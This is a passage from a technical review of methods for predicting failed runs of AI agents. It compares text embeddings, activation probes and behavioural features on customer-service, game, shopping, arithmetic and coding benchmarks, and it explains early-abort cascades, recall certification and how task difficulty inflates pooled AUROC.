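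The size of the drop in the text score is uncertain because the two corpora in the swap contain only 21 and 13 successes. Mixing domains also makes text look weaker than it is. With Qwen2.5-32B as the customer and the older sampling method, the text embedding still scored 0.745 on airline runs alone. In the main corpus, the embedding scored higher within each domain than on both together. About 60% of the pairs behind the pooled score compare a failed run from one domain with a success from the other. An operator with a separate monitor for each domain never has to make that comparison.

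The advantage of activations may also depend on the agent. When Mistral-Small-24B replaced Llama on airline tasks, text scored 0.71 and the internal distance 0.64. That test had only 50 runs, and the intervals overlap widely.

The text score may change again with real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and uniform in style than the people, and gave complete information earlier. The choice of simulator can also affect how often the agent succeeds. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate on retail tasks differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two simulators. An operator who calibrates a text monitor on simulated customers should therefore check it on real conversations. The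 internal distance needs the same check, because Naagarajan and Streif tested it only with simulated customers.

### Wrong answers in arithmetic and finance

Most agents that Naagarajan and Streif tried on tau-bench succeeded too rarely to provide a reference. They therefore tested other models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. They gave the agents a calculator and defined failure as a confident wrong answer. The table shows AUROC.

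| Task and agent | Runs (successes) | Transcript length | Text embedding | Internal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 (29) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,319 (852) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-Small-24B | 300 (233) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 300 (256) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 191 (58) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
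| FinQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 191 (74) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Mistral-Small-24B | 191 (97) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The internal distance scored higher than text in six of the seven tests. The difference was statistically significant in three, before correction for the number of comparisons. Text scored slightly higher for Mistral-Small-24B on GSM8K, but using only the last step instead of the maximum across steps would have raised the internal score to 0.67 and produced a tie.

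Transcript length, the harder baseline to beat, did better than the internal distance in two tests and equally well in a third. The results support using activations to detect wrong answers as well as omissions, but an operator should first check whether transcript length works just as well.

### Combining the signals and setting the alarm

Naagarajan and Streif also combined the internal distance, the text distance and a check for tool errors. They expressed each signal s in standard deviations from its mean over the trusted runs and added the results with equal weight:

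D = Σ (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The combination scored an AUROC of 0.813, apparently on the older corpus, the only one with the tool-error signal. Text alone scored 0.805 on that corpus and the internal distance 0.781, so the combination was only slightly better than text alone. Choosing the weights with failure labels added only 0.003.

The combined detector can still catch cases that one signal misses. The internal distance flagged the run with the made-up order number, in which the agent's text resembled a normal exchange. The text embedding flagged a run with only a single transfer to a human, which provided just one step of activations to measure.

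At a 10% false-positive rate, the combined detector caught 63% of failures in the older corpus. Its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% fail. At a stricter threshold, with a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 58% of failures, and its precision would be 0.38 and 0.10 at those same failure rates.

An operator also needs a new reference for each domain and each agent. Even changing how the same agent samples its words lowered the internal score on airline tasks from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new reference brought it back to 0.814. Naagarajan and Streif found that the score changed little with as few as five trusted runs, but in that test the reference used to score a successful run could include that same run. On the older retail runs, which had five successes, the internal distance scored 0.473 once they left each success out of its own reference. Agents that rarely succeed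 are therefore difficult to monitor this way. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in only 3 of 50 airline runs, so collecting 64 trusted runs, as in the main corpus, would take roughly a thousand attempts.

### Naming the step where a run failed

Once a monitor has flagged a failed run, an operator may want to know which step caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif look for this step by replaying the run. After each step, they apply the correct database changes and check whether the run can still reach the right final state. The decisive step is the first one after which it cannot. Only 66 of the 596 failures in the main corpus (11.1%) have such a step, with a share of 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail. For all other failures, they label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step.

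A rule that always names the last step can therefore score well without using the run's content. On three sets of runs in which most failures were omissions, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while choosing the step with the largest internal distance was right only 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. The last-step rule does well because of the labelling convention. On 38 failures where replay confirmed the decisive step, the best position-only rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as a random guess.

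Labels from LLM judges have a different problem, which is that they often mark a step that did not lower the agent's chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. For 66% of the judges' labels for the first mistake, the chance of success did not drop at the labelled step. The judges picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers.

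Activations may still help to find faulty steps. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a model to reconstruct the sequence of activations in successful runs, then scored each step of a failed run by its reconstruction error. The method detected human-labelled faulty steps with an AUROC of 0.629 on the kind of tool-calling task used in training and 0.758 on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Yeh and colleagues compared it with choosing a step at random and with always choosing the first step, but not with always choosing the last. On Who&When this probably matters little, because Naagarajan and Streif found that the best position-based rule was right only 12% to 16% of the time.

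## Predicting failure in the first rounds of a game or shopping task

Naagarajan and Streif scored each run as a whole, after the agent had already used its tokens. A monitor that detected a failing run within its first few steps could stop it and save the remaining tokens. Ruan and colleagues built such a monitor from linear probes and compared it with a scorer that uses only the agent's outward behaviour. Any such monitor will sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded, so they also developed a procedure that keeps the loss of successful runs below a level the operator chooses.

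### The tasks and the two scorers

TextCraft is a text-based game in which the agent has to craft a target item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent receives a request, searches, clicks on products and options, and buys an item. According to *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), the shop has a catalogue of 1.18 million real Amazon products, and the usual rule for success is that the purchase must match every attribute in the request.

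The agents were three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each model attempted 100 TextCraft tasks eight times and 200 WebShop tasks four times, or 800 runs per model in each environment. A run could last up to 20 steps (which Ruan and colleagues call rounds) in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop.

Each of the first six rounds has its own probe, trained on the residual stream at the last token of the agent's action. The behaviour-only scorer is also a logistic regression, but its input is only five numbers. Two are average log-probabilities of the agent's action tokens, one for the current round and one for earlier rounds. A low average means the model gave little probability to the tokens it chose. The other three numbers are the number of tokens generated, the length of the transcript so far, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment's reply contained a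 word such as "error", "invalid" or "fail". A third scorer combines these five numbers with the activations.

### Probe against behaviour by round

On TextCraft, the probe's AUROC was already 0.86 in round 1 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the signal took longer to appear. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.591 in round 1, 0.896 in round 3 and above 0.92 in later rounds. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe was close to guessing until after round 2. The behaviour-only scorer was barely better than guessing in round 1 and became informative only around rounds 3 to 4. More than a third of all runs had ended by then, so stopping failing runs at that point saves fewer tokens.

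The first-round comparison favours the probe, however. Two of the five behavioural numbers describe earlier rounds, so they carry no information in round 1, and the other three don't capture the task's goal or which action the agent chose. The probe's input is a vector of thousands of numbers that the network computed from both the task description and the action. Its early lead therefore shows that this vector contains more information than three crude measurements, but a classifier that used the words of the task might also have done well in round 1.

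The AUROC for each round covers only the runs still under way, so the set of runs changes between rounds. This matters most on TextCraft, where many runs end early. WebShop runs last longer, so the rise from 0.591 to 0.896 probably reflects a real gain in information as the agent searches and clicks.

### How the abort cascade works

Using a probe to stop failing runs also requires a rule for when to stop. Stopping in round 1 saves the most tokens, but on WebShop the probe is still unreliable at that point. Ruan and colleagues therefore use a cascade of six gates, one in each of the first six rounds. Each gate stops the run if the run's failure score exceeds that gate's threshold. The operator sets a target recall, such as 90%, where recall is the share of successful runs that pass every gate.

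False alarms add up over repeated checks, so controlling each gate separately is not enough. If six gates each pass 95% of successful runs but stop different ones, only 70% of successful runs pass all six. The procedure therefore sets thresholds for single gates in one stage and checks the whole cascade in another.

The first stage uses a fifth of the tasks. Each gate has a budget, the share of successful runs it must let through. Suppose n successful runs reach the gate and k of them pass at some threshold. The observed share k/n may be high by luck, so Ruan and colleagues use a lower confidence bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the value p that solves

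P(X ≥ k) = 0.05

where X is the number of runs that pass if each of the n runs passes independently with probability p. For example, if 98 of 100 successful runs pass, the bound is 0.938. That threshold meets a budget of 0.90 but not one of 0.95. The gate then takes the lowest threshold that meets its budget, because a lower threshold stops more runs.

The second stage chooses the six budgets. Each can be 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 or 1, where 1 switches the gate off, so there are 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. Ruan and colleagues simulate all of them on another fifth of the tasks. Among the combinations whose recall is at least 2 percentage points above the target, they choose the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the cascade stops no runs. They test on the remaining 60% of tasks and repeat the whole procedure with 20 random seeds.

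The 2-point margin is needed because the best of 46,656 combinations may have ranked first by luck. Ruan and colleagues tested the margin on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B. Without it, recall on the test set fell below the target in up to 12 of 20 repetitions, depending on the target, compared with at most 4 when the margin was used. The margin reduced savings by about one percentage point at a 90% recall target and about ten at 95%.

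### What it takes to certify a recall target

The margin makes a shortfall less likely but does not rule it out. For a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues propose freezing the chosen cascade and testing it once on new runs that were not used in the search. The same Clopper-Pearson bound then applies to the cascade as a whole.

The number of successful runs in this new sample limits what the operator can certify, however good the probe is. In the best case all n of them pass, and the bound becomes

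p = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successes, the highest target the sample can support at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/114) = 0.974, because a cascade that kept only 97.4% of successful runs would still pass all 114 about 5% of the time. If the cascade stops one of the 114, this limit drops to 0.959. A target of 0.98 needs at least 149 successes, and 0.99 needs 299. An agent that succeeds half the time would have to make about 600 attempts to produce 299 successes.

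The same arithmetic limits the individual gates. A fifth of 800 runs is 160, so a gate could use a budget of 0.98 only if at least 149 of those 160 runs were still under way and went on to succeed. In most cases, the two strictest budgets must have effectively switched the gate off.

The guarantee assumes that runs are independent, but eight attempts at one task tend to share an outcome. In TextCraft, 160 runs cover only 20 tasks, so they carry less information than 160 runs of different tasks would. The guarantee also applies only to future runs that resemble the sample, and a threshold can transfer badly to other tasks. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a text monitor for coding agents to stop at most 5% of successful runs in one collection of tasks. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the same threshold stopped 28% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs.

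Ruan and colleagues treat certification as optional, and the savings they report come from cascades chosen with the margin alone.

### How many tokens the cascade saves

The table shows the share of generated tokens saved on the test tasks, using the scorer that combines activations with behaviour. The single-gate results are for the best cascade with only one active gate.

| Environment and model | Single gate, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
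|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Average recall on the test tasks stayed within 0.024 of the target throughout. The savings varied more, with standard deviations of about 6 to 12 percentage points at the 90% target.

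Skipping a tenth of all runs at random would also keep about 90% of the successes and save about 10% of the tokens. The cascade saves more than that in every row. The single gate does not save more for two of the three models on WebShop, although it may have kept more successes than the target required.

The token savings are also a little smaller when measured per success. With the cascade, Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft uses 39.8% of the original tokens and keeps 90% of the successes, so each success takes 0.398 / 0.90 = 44% as many tokens as before. For Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, the figure is 84%.

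These savings cover only generated tokens, not the cost of capturing activations or of collecting runs for training. Ruan and colleagues give a formula for when the investment pays off:

N = C / (s × c − m)

C is the one-time cost of the data and probes, c is the average cost of a run, s is the share saved, and m is the cost of monitoring one run. If the only costs are the 800 training runs and the cascade saves 45%, the operator breaks even after about 1,780 further runs (800 / 0.45). Any monitoring cost raises that number.

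ALFWorld, the simulated household, tested how the cascade performs when successes are scarce. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250 of 477 runs, the cascade saved 10.7% of tokens at a 95% target. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106, and even at a 90% target the cascade saved 4.3% while keeping 96% of successes, about what random skipping would achieve. The probe's AUROC was still 0.764, so the shortage of successes was probably the main obstacle. A gate needs at least 29 successes for a budget of 0.90, and a fifth of 106 is only about 21.

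### Would richer behavioural features close the gap?

Ruan and colleagues compared the scorers by putting each into the same cascade with a 95% target. The gap was widest for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, where the probe saved 41.6% of tokens and the behaviour-only scorer saved 9.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe saved 42.2% and the behaviour-only scorer 24.8%. Adding the five behavioural numbers to the probe did not improve it for any pairing of model and task.

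They conclude that the activations already encode whatever information these five numbers contain. The result is weak evidence about behaviour in general, because the five numbers leave out so much. An average log-probability can hide a single doubtful choice. If 19 of an action's 20 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.10, the average is the same as if all 20 had a probability of 0.88, even though the uncertain token may be the name of the product. The scorer also has no measure of repetition, progress or which action the agent took.

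*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses similar inputs but keeps the ten lowest token probabilities of each step and measures how much each step repeats the previous one. It uses boosted decision trees instead of a linear model. In web research and coding tasks, it reduced the energy wasted on failed runs by 15% to 20% while losing under 5% of successes.

The text of a run seems to improve prediction further. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) compares monitors on coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B at a target false-positive rate of 5%. Its text monitor saved 20.4% of tokens, against 12.5% for AgentStop and 11.4% for a rule based only on duration. Some of that advantage may come from the text monitor's training, which also used the results of intermediate tests. Huang and colleagues similarly found that more detail helps. PrefixGuard, which uses the full record of each step, beat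 a recurrent network given only tool names and status codes by 12 to 22 percentage points of AUPRC, depending on the benchmark.

*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests early stopping on WebShop itself. An agent makes up to 15 attempts at a task, and a predictor that uses no activations stops any attempt that seems unlikely to improve on the best result so far. For Qwen3.5-4B, a predictor using 91 statistics about the actions, the replies and the agent's progress saved 27.0% of tokens, and adding the text of the actions raised this to 37.2%. Adding the text also stopped more attempts that would have been useful, so the final results kept 95.5% of their quality without stopping, compared with 97.5% for the statistics alone. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-6 Luna, because the text raised savings from 53.4% to 68.0% while quality barely changed (98.5% and 98.3%). On ALFWorld, however,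 the text brought no extra savings for GPT-6 Luna.

These savings cannot be compared directly with the cascade's, because Zhao and colleagues also count input tokens and allow repeated attempts. They do show that a monitor of behaviour on WebShop can do much better than one that uses only five numbers. Ruan and colleagues limit their claim to the features they tested and suggest placing richer monitors in the same cascade. Until someone does so on the same runs, the size of the probe's advantage over a good text monitor remains unknown.

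### Goal drift in household tasks

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests whether an agent's activations show that it is losing track of its goal. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on ALFWorld tasks such as heating an object or putting it in a given place. Linear probes predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, far above a baseline based on the agent's behaviour.

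A prediction made three steps in advance may still come late in the run. In ALFWorld, success ends the run, while failing agents often continue to the step limit, so the step number alone can reveal the outcome. To test this, the study removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the step number could predict. The AUROC remained at 0.939 or higher at every layer, so step number explains only a small part of the score, unless the activations encode it nonlinearly.

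Two other controls test whether the probe, which has thousands of weights, is fitting noise. One shuffles the outcome labels before training, and the other replaces the activations with random projections of them. Probes trained in these ways scored far below the real one. The real probe also worked on types of household task that were not in its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.99. The result held for a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

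The AUROC was lower on newly collected data. It was 0.88 to 0.91 in two collections with new random seeds and 0.88 to 0.90 on a separate set of ALFWorld tasks. These lower figures better indicate what an operator could expect.

The study also trained separate probes for different kinds of failure. The probes' directions had cosines of at least 0.79 with each other (angles of at most 38 degrees), which the study interprets as a single "about-to-fail" direction. If so, the probe could warn of failure but would indicate little about what had gone wrong.

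### Hard tasks or failing runs

Splitting the data by task, as Ruan and colleagues did, prevents a probe from memorising which tasks failed, but the probe can still learn general signs of difficulty. If tasks with long recipes usually fail, for example, a probe can learn to recognise long recipes in the training tasks and use them to predict failure in the test tasks. It would then separate hard tasks from easy ones without detecting anything specific to the run.

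AUROC rewards this because almost all of the pairs it compares come from different tasks. If a task has f failed and s successful runs, the share of pairs from the same task is

Σ (f × s) / (Σf × Σs)

with each sum over all tasks. Suppose every TextCraft task had four failures and four successes. The share would be 100 × 16 / (400 × 400) = 1%. No other mix of outcomes gives a higher share when every task has the same number of attempts, and for the 200 WebShop tasks the maximum is 0.5%. At least 99% of the first-round score therefore depends on comparisons between different tasks.

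In round 1 of TextCraft, attempts at the same task differ only in the agent's first action, so the AUROC of 0.86 probably depends a lot on task difficulty. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC rose by 0.3 over the two rounds after the first. The task description was in the prompt from the start, so the probe must have detected something that emerged during the run. That could still be a property of the task, such as search results that contain no suitable product in any attempt.

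The controls in *Goal-Drift Probes* leave the same question open. Tests on new types of task show that the failure signal is not tied to one type, but tasks of the same type can still differ in difficulty. The activations contain information about the task, since another probe identified it with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%.

A within-task AUROC would show whether the probes predict which runs fail or only which tasks are hard. Ruan and colleagues do not report one, although they have four or eight attempts at every task, and the abstract of *Goal-Drift Probes* does not list one among its controls. The within-task value would probably be much lower, because *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found that early probes on coding runs scored only about 0.51 within tasks.

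## Repeated attempts at the same coding task

The figure of 0.51 comes from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, in which EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues (2026) compare failed and successful attempts by the same model at the same task. They start with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that ignores what happens in each attempt and scores it by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 attempts. Within each task, its AUROC is exactly 0.500, because all ten attempts have the same score.

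### Splitting the AUROC in two

The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 18 of these, both runs come from the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts half. In 81 of the other 82, the failed run comes from the hard task, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. The total is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

Any pooled AUROC splits in this way:

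A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task, A_within is the AUROC over those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs. For the Django runs, w = 0.18, A_within = 0.5 and A_cross = 81/82 = 0.988. Tasks that always fail or always succeed contribute no pairs to A_within.

In TextCraft, at most 1% of the pairs of one failing and one successful run came from the same task, and this share shrinks as the number of tasks grows. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues report a share of at most 0.068% for their main collections of runs. Even at 0.068%, a monitor that went from guessing to perfect ranking within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.0003. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures whether a monitor can tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

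### The runs and the difficulty oracle

| Collection | Agent model | Runs | Tasks | Model-task pairs with both outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models, 8B to 405B | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SWE-bench Verified | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 203 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
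| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 174 | – |

LiveClawBench contains assistant tasks from ten domains, and the other collections contain coding tasks. The SWE-bench Verified runs come from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) and consist of ten attempts at each of 500 real software issues. Their records include the exact tokens the model processed, so researchers can recover the activations by running those tokens through the model again.

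The main control is a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by its model's failure rate on that task, as in the Django example. For the pooled AUROC, that rate excludes the run being scored. The oracle's pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, compared with the 0.85 to 0.94 reported for published monitors. Its within-task AUROC is 0.5 by construction.

An operator can use such an oracle only for tasks that an agent has already attempted. For new tasks, a predictor based on the issue text and repository name scored about 0.60 on SWE-agent and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty and domain labels scored 0.826, 0.134 higher than a monitor trained on the runs themselves.

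The same problem affects customer-service runs. On tau2-bench, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues scored each run by how often the model failed its other attempts at the same task (usually about three attempts). Across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration, this score had a median pooled AUROC of 0.855. Other pooled scores on that benchmark, including those of Advani's word-count detectors, should also be checked within tasks.

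### Monitors that use text and actions

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained their own monitors on features such as message lengths, error words, repetition, tool variety and the words in the transcript. They kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each training split. The table shows the results on SWE-agent, where a turn is roughly one step.

| Turns observed | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
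|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

More than half of the runs had ended by turn 20, so the rise could come from a change in which runs remain. To test this, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues followed only the 63,657 runs that reached ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal grows as a run continues.

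On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, although the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. The choice of features explains little of the difference between SWE-rebench and SWE-agent, because using the SWE-rebench features on SWE-agent changed the results by at most 0.035.

The agent's capability may explain more. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.662. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The individual scores are noisy, because an average of 29 tasks per model had both successful and failed runs, and chance alone would typically move a score by about 0.08. But the SWE-agent runs show the same trend. After ten turns, AUROC was 0.636 for the 8B Llama model and 0.569 for the 405B one. The models also differ in ways other than capability,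 so capability may not be the cause. If the trend holds for newer agents, early monitoring will become harder as they improve.

Existing monitors did no better early in a run. One of them, by Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduces each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and counts which activity follows which. The estimated probability that activity a follows activity q is

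P(a | q) = (count of a after q + 1) / (count of all activities after q + number of activities)

A run is unusual if it contains many improbable transitions. A transition with probability P adds −log₂ P bits to the run's total. Suppose there are 25 activities and the data contain 100 transitions from "edit", 74 of them to "run tests". After adding one to the count of each possible transition, the probability of going from "edit" to "run tests" is 75/125 = 0.60, which adds about 0.7 bits. A transition from "edit" that never occurred in the data has a probability of 1/125 and adds about 7 bits.

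Cho and colleagues report a pooled AUROC of 0.799 for their monitor on complete SWE-agent runs. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor and got 0.806, so their version appears faithful. After one turn, however, the rebuilt monitor's AUROC was only 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

They also tested the released features of a monitor from Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, which stops a run once a classifier is confident of success or failure. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its within-task AUROC could only be 0.5. Within-task values were 0.45 to 0.52 over the first five steps and stayed below 0.58 even at the end. (Dubey's log-based monitor reached only 0.55 to 0.57 late in the run.)

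This is a smaller problem for EarlyEval than it may seem, because Shi and colleagues designed it to make benchmarking cheaper, and knowing which tasks are hard helps with that. EarlyEval cut 13% to 26% of steps while changing an agent's measured success rate by one or two percentage points on average. But knowing which tasks are hard is not enough for an operator deciding whether to stop a particular run.

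*Continue or Restart?* (2026), a second study of coding agents, reached a similar result. A monitor based on early actions and text embeddings had a within-task AUROC of 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, when only 23% of the runs were still active. For some combinations of agent and model, the 90% confidence interval lay entirely between 0.47 and 0.53, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a signal because it rules out all but a very small one.

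### Checkpoints that reveal the length of the run

Some published scores are also too high because the monitor is tested at a fixed fraction of each run. For example, if every run is scored after 25% of its steps, a 20-step run is cut at step 5 and an 80-step run at step 20, so the amount of text reveals how long the full run is. Failed runs are often longer, so a classifier can use the amount of text to predict failure. A live monitor can't do this because nobody knows the final length while the agent is still working.

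EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues call this look-ahead leakage and measured it with the rebuilt monitor. The monitor's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint. It fell to 0.566 when the checkpoint was a fixed turn that gave the monitor a similar amount of the run, and to 0.571 when it was a fixed number of tokens. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. A checkpoint at a fraction of the step limit avoids this problem because the operator sets the limit in advance.

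### Probes on the same runs

Activations could contain information that these text and action features miss. To test this, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues recorded the residual stream of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at the last token the agent wrote after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. They trained linear probes on it at four layers, again keeping each task on one side of the split.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. One combination of layer and turn for Qwen reached 0.551 and remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but no combination for Laguna was significant after correction. The procedure gave the expected scores on two controls, 1.000 for a feature that encoded the outcome and about 0.5 for random noise.

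Probes could still predict a run's length from the activations almost perfectly (R² up to 0.98) and identify its repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Both length and repository help to separate hard tasks from easy ones. On the Laguna runs, the three-number length baseline beat the best probe in pooled AUROC at all four turns, by 0.029 to 0.093, even though it was at chance within tasks.

Silva and colleagues had obtained much higher scores with the same two models. Their probes predicted whether the agent's current code passed the tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna on SWE-bench Verified. This is a different question, because code can change from failing to passing during a run and the probes covered all stages of the run. They did not report within-task scores either. When they trained probes to predict the state of Laguna's code 50 steps ahead, the AUROC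 levelled off at about 0.52 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.60 on SWE-bench Pro. A stable property such as task difficulty could explain why the AUROC stayed above 0.5.

The null result for probes covers two models and only the first ten turns, while the median run on SWE-bench Verified took 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also dropped Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens because of memory constraints, leaving 142 of the 203 tasks with both outcomes. With a standard error of 0.0193, their test could reliably detect only values above 0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554, so it could easily have missed a true value of 0.53.

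The probe may also have missed a signal because of how it was trained. When a probe is trained on runs of many tasks, learning to predict task difficulty can reduce its error most, so it may not learn a weaker sign that a particular run is failing.

### The same confound in mathematical reasoning

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested a remedy for this, comparing attempts at the same problem, on language models that solve mathematics problems without tools. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. Bulut first reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of the model's reasoning. Its AUROC across all problems pooled together was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested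 up to token 512.

The pooled score fell to about 0.55 by token 32 and stayed there. Bulut concludes that the probe had picked up traces of the question, which faded as the model wrote more.

As a remedy, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training, so the probe could no longer use differences between problems. Its within-problem AUROC was still only 0.490 after four tokens, but reached 0.556 after 32. Most of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of these, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Activations can therefore reveal some failing attempts, but few of the failing attempts on hard problems.

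Many studies of reasoning use only one attempt per problem. In that case w = 0, and no analysis of the pooled score can separate the effect of the attempt from that of the problem. Bulut also shows that problem difficulty alone can predict success well. In 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the results of other attempts at the same problem (usually just one other attempt) predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise reports a sharp drop in AUROC when it compares only answers to the same question.

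### Could the early-abort probes still be right?

The probes behind the abort cascade scored 0.86 in the first round of TextCraft. This result and the 0.51 could both be correct, even though the probes are very similar in design. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in metrics, because Ruan and colleagues report pooled AUROC, on which a difficulty oracle can score above 0.9.

The agents and tasks do differ in ways that could produce a real signal in the games. Ruan and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and weak agents' failures seem easier to recognise. Their WebShop runs also last at most ten rounds, so by round 3 an agent is at least 30% of the way through, whereas ten turns are less than a fifth of a median Laguna run. The later scores on WebShop may therefore partly reflect failing runs.

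A within-task AUROC on the existing runs would go a long way towards deciding this. If the probe were guessing within tasks, the standard deviation of its score would be

√(Σ f × s × (f + s + 1) / 12) / Σ f × s

where f and s are the numbers of failed and successful attempts at each task. Suppose half of the 100 TextCraft tasks had four of each. The standard deviation would be 0.031, and the test could reliably detect a value above about 0.59. The precision would be similar on WebShop if half of its 200 tasks had two failures and two successes. To separate the effect of the agent from that of the task, someone would also have to test small models on coding tasks and stronger ones on WebShop.

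*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* gives some evidence that a monitor can use information from the run itself if it waits before raising alarms. Its monitor is trained partly by comparing a failed and a successful run of the same task, and it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. Despite this delay, it saved at least 14.6% of tokens with each of four agent models at a target false-positive rate of 5%. Removing the recent steps from the monitor's input lowered recall at a 15% false-positive rate from 58.1% to 44.9%, so those steps helped, but most of the recall did not depend on them.

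### How accurate a monitor must be before stopping helps

How an operator should use a monitor depends on whether it detects difficult tasks or failing runs. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues simulated an operator who has a fixed budget of tokens and wants to solve as many tasks as possible. In each round, a policy picks a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, deducts the tokens it used from the budget and returns its outcome.

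One policy, budgeted Thompson sampling, uses information about difficulty to choose the next task. It keeps a probability distribution for the success rate of each task, starting from the results of another model:

Beta(1 + λ × successes, 1 + λ × failures)

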